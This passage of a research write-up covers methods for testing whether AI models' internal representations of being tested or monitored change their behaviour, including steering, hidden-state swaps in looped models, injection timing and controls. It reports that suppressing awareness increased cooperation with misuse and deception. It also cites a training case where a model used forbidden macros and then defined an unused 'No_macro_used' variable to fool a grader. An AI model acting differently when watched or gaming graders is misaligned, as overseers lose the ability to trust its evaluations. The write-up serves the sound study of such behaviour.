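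To test whether the representations affected behaviour, Anthropic built three directions from matched prompts. The first contrasted recognising a test with not recognising one, the second contrasted monitored with unmonitored outputs, and the third contrasted an agent that behaves differently when observed with one that doesn't. Anthropic subtracted each direction at every layer of an earlier version of the model, at a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average activation length in the middle layer. It found that this was roughly the highest strength that kept strange outputs negligible. Heidari and colleagues used strengths up to 1.0 on most of their models, but at only one layer at a time.

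All three directions reduced verbalised awareness and moderately increased misbehaviour. Cooperation with human misuse increased the most, while obeying harmful system prompts and deceiving users increased less. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. The control directions came from sentence pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station", and had modest or insignificant effects.

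This is better evidence that the model uses the direction than either open-model study provides, because the outcome measured was behaviour and the controls were contrasts between real sentences. But reduced suspicion is a plausible alternative explanation. Prompts about recognising a test may also involve suspicion of the other party, and a less suspicious model would help with misuse more often whether or not it thought about tests. Controls built from sentences about trains cannot rule this out. A more demanding control would be a direction for distrust of a user's motives, built from prompts that don't mention testing.

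Anthropic also describes cases from training where the text descriptions referred to a grader that the model never mentioned. In one case, Mythos Preview used macros despite instructions not to, then defined an unused variable called "No_macro_used". Anthropic had not tested whether the hidden reasoning caused this behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 addresses the question for Mythos 5 and reports that steering against grader awareness changed how the model communicated in coding environments.

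### Swapping states partway through a loop

For a recurrent-depth model, the best template is the hidden-state swap Sesodia and colleagues did on their small looped transformers. They ran two prompts that listed the same 16-node cycle but started from different nodes. After a chosen iteration, they copied the second run's state into the first and ran the remaining iterations. If the model continues from its hidden state, the first run should then give the second prompt's answer.

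In two of the three main runs, which differed only in their random seed, it did so every time once the swap came after the second of eight iterations. In the third run, the swap had to come after the sixth. An untrained model gave neither answer. Sesodia and colleagues had to swap the state at two positions, the one just before the answer and the first digit of the answer. When they swapped only the position before the answer, the second digit of a two-digit answer changed in fewer than a tenth of cases. A researcher who swapped only that position and checked only the complete answer could have wrongly concluded that the state didn't matter.

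A harder version of the swap test used two different cycles. If the hidden state contained only the current node, the model should have continued from that node along the first prompt's cycle. This happened above chance in only one of five runs, and in that run, in at most 19% of cases. The swaps show that the model uses its state, but not that it follows a step-by-step procedure that works on any cycle.

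In the same models, whether a probe could decode a node did not reliably show whether the model was using it. A linear probe could still decode a node for about two iterations after the model had moved past it, although the output layer gave such nodes at most 10% probability. Another model, with 16 iterations, correctly answered 99% of eight-hop questions even though a probe could never decode hops 2 to 7. All these models have at most 26 million parameters and don't re-read the prompt at each iteration, so the timing may not be the same in Huginn or Ouro.

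For evaluation awareness, the two prompts could be identical token for token, except that one names an invented evaluator and the other an invented customer. The test would be whether an organism's marker, such as §, follows the swapped state. In Ouro, swapping the state at every position provides little evidence, because from that iteration on the model is mostly processing the other prompt. Swapping only the last position, or a few positions after the company's name, is more informative. Even then, the model can attend to the original name and overwrite the swapped state.

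### Injecting once or at every iteration

Later iterations can shrink or amplify a direction added earlier. In the one-number version of a loop, each iteration multiplies the state by a, so a push of size 1 after iteration s leaves this much after iteration T:

effect of one injection = a^(T − s)

If the researcher repeats the push after every iteration from s to T, the effects add up:

effect of repeated injection = 1 + a + a² + … + a^(T − s)

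For eight iterations, starting after the second:

| a | One injection | Repeated injection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 1.2 | 2.99 | 12.92 |

With a = 0.5, a single push has almost vanished by the last iteration, so a null result would show only that the loop had erased it. Huginn probably behaves this way. Removing a direction once should also fail in Huginn, because the next iteration takes the prompt vectors as input again and can restore what was removed. Researchers have to repeat the edit or apply it to the prompt vectors.

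With a = 0.5, about half of the total effect of repeated injection comes from the final push, so a positive result is weak evidence that awareness mattered early on. Injecting in short windows, such as iterations 1–2 and then 3–4, gives better information about timing. The strengths should be adjusted so that each window shifts the final state by the same amount along u, because otherwise a difference between windows could be due to dose instead of timing.

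Ouro complicates this test because it rescales its state after every iteration. If a researcher adds a vector as long as the state and perpendicular to it, rescaling shrinks the original content to 71% of its former size. Adding the same vector in four iterations shrinks it to about 10%, ignoring everything else the loop does. The model would then fail because the added vector had displaced most of the information from the prompt, regardless of what the direction represented.

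It is therefore worth measuring how long an edit lasts before interpreting its effect. The researcher can run the same prompt with and without the injection, from the same random initial state, and record the difference between the two states after every iteration. An edit that fades at its own position may still affect the answer if attention has already carried its effect to other positions, so the measurement should cover those positions too.

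### Latent tokens and denoising steps

In a continuous-thought model, the equivalent is to replace one latent token, such as z₃, with its counterpart from the matched prompt and let the model compute z₄ onwards. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* used a similar swap for arithmetic. Every later latent token also draws on the original prompt, so the model may restore what the swap changed. Replacing all the latent tokens from z₃ to the last one prevents this. If the behaviour changes only when all of them are replaced, the model can evidently recover from a single swap. If neither replacement changes the behaviour, the information probably reaches the answer by another route, such as directly from the prompt. For steering, m should be the average length of the latent token itself, because latent tokens and prompt activations may differ greatly in size. In CODI, the researcher must also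 choose whether to edit zₖ or the processed vector g(zₖ) that the model takes in.

A standard diffusion model discards its hidden states after each denoising step, so an edit can reach later steps only by changing which tokens the sampler keeps. If the sampler keeps two of 96 predictions and the edit changes neither, the rest of the run will be identical to an unedited run with the same random choices. A null result from one injection is therefore almost uninformative unless the researcher checks whether the edit changed the kept tokens.

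The cleaner test uses a single step. The researcher places the same partly masked draft after both prompts, copies the activations of the masked positions from one run to the other at a middle layer, and measures the probability of § at the marker's position in that step. The researcher can then inject at every step to see whether the full answer changes. In diffusion models that carry hidden states from step to step, an edit can persist without changing any words, so the measurements for looped models apply.

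### Controls

One random direction is too few for a control, as the Llama results show. If the probe direction and 19 random directions of the same length are each tried with both signs, a probe direction with no special effect has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all the random ones. Directions of equal length can still disturb the model by different amounts, because its activations vary much more along some directions than others. Some of the controls should therefore come from contrasts between real prompts, like Anthropic's sentences about trains, or from the original pairs with their labels shuffled. In a looped model, the controls need the same injection schedule as the probe direction.

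To check whether the intervention damages the model in general, the researcher should run ordinary tasks under every condition, including the random directions, and count empty, repetitive and unfinished answers. It also helps to know how much the results vary without any intervention. When Nayan and colleagues compared identical harmless prompts, compliance differed by at most 0.0083, or one prompt in 120.

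If suppressing the probed direction works by removing the model's awareness of a test, it should change behaviour mainly on prompts the model would otherwise have recognised as tests. Suppose suppression raises cooperation with misuse from 5% to 12% on prompts the model normally takes for tests, and from 10% to 11% on matched prompts it takes for real deployment. That would support the awareness explanation. If cooperation rose by 7 points on both, a general loss of caution would explain the result just as well.
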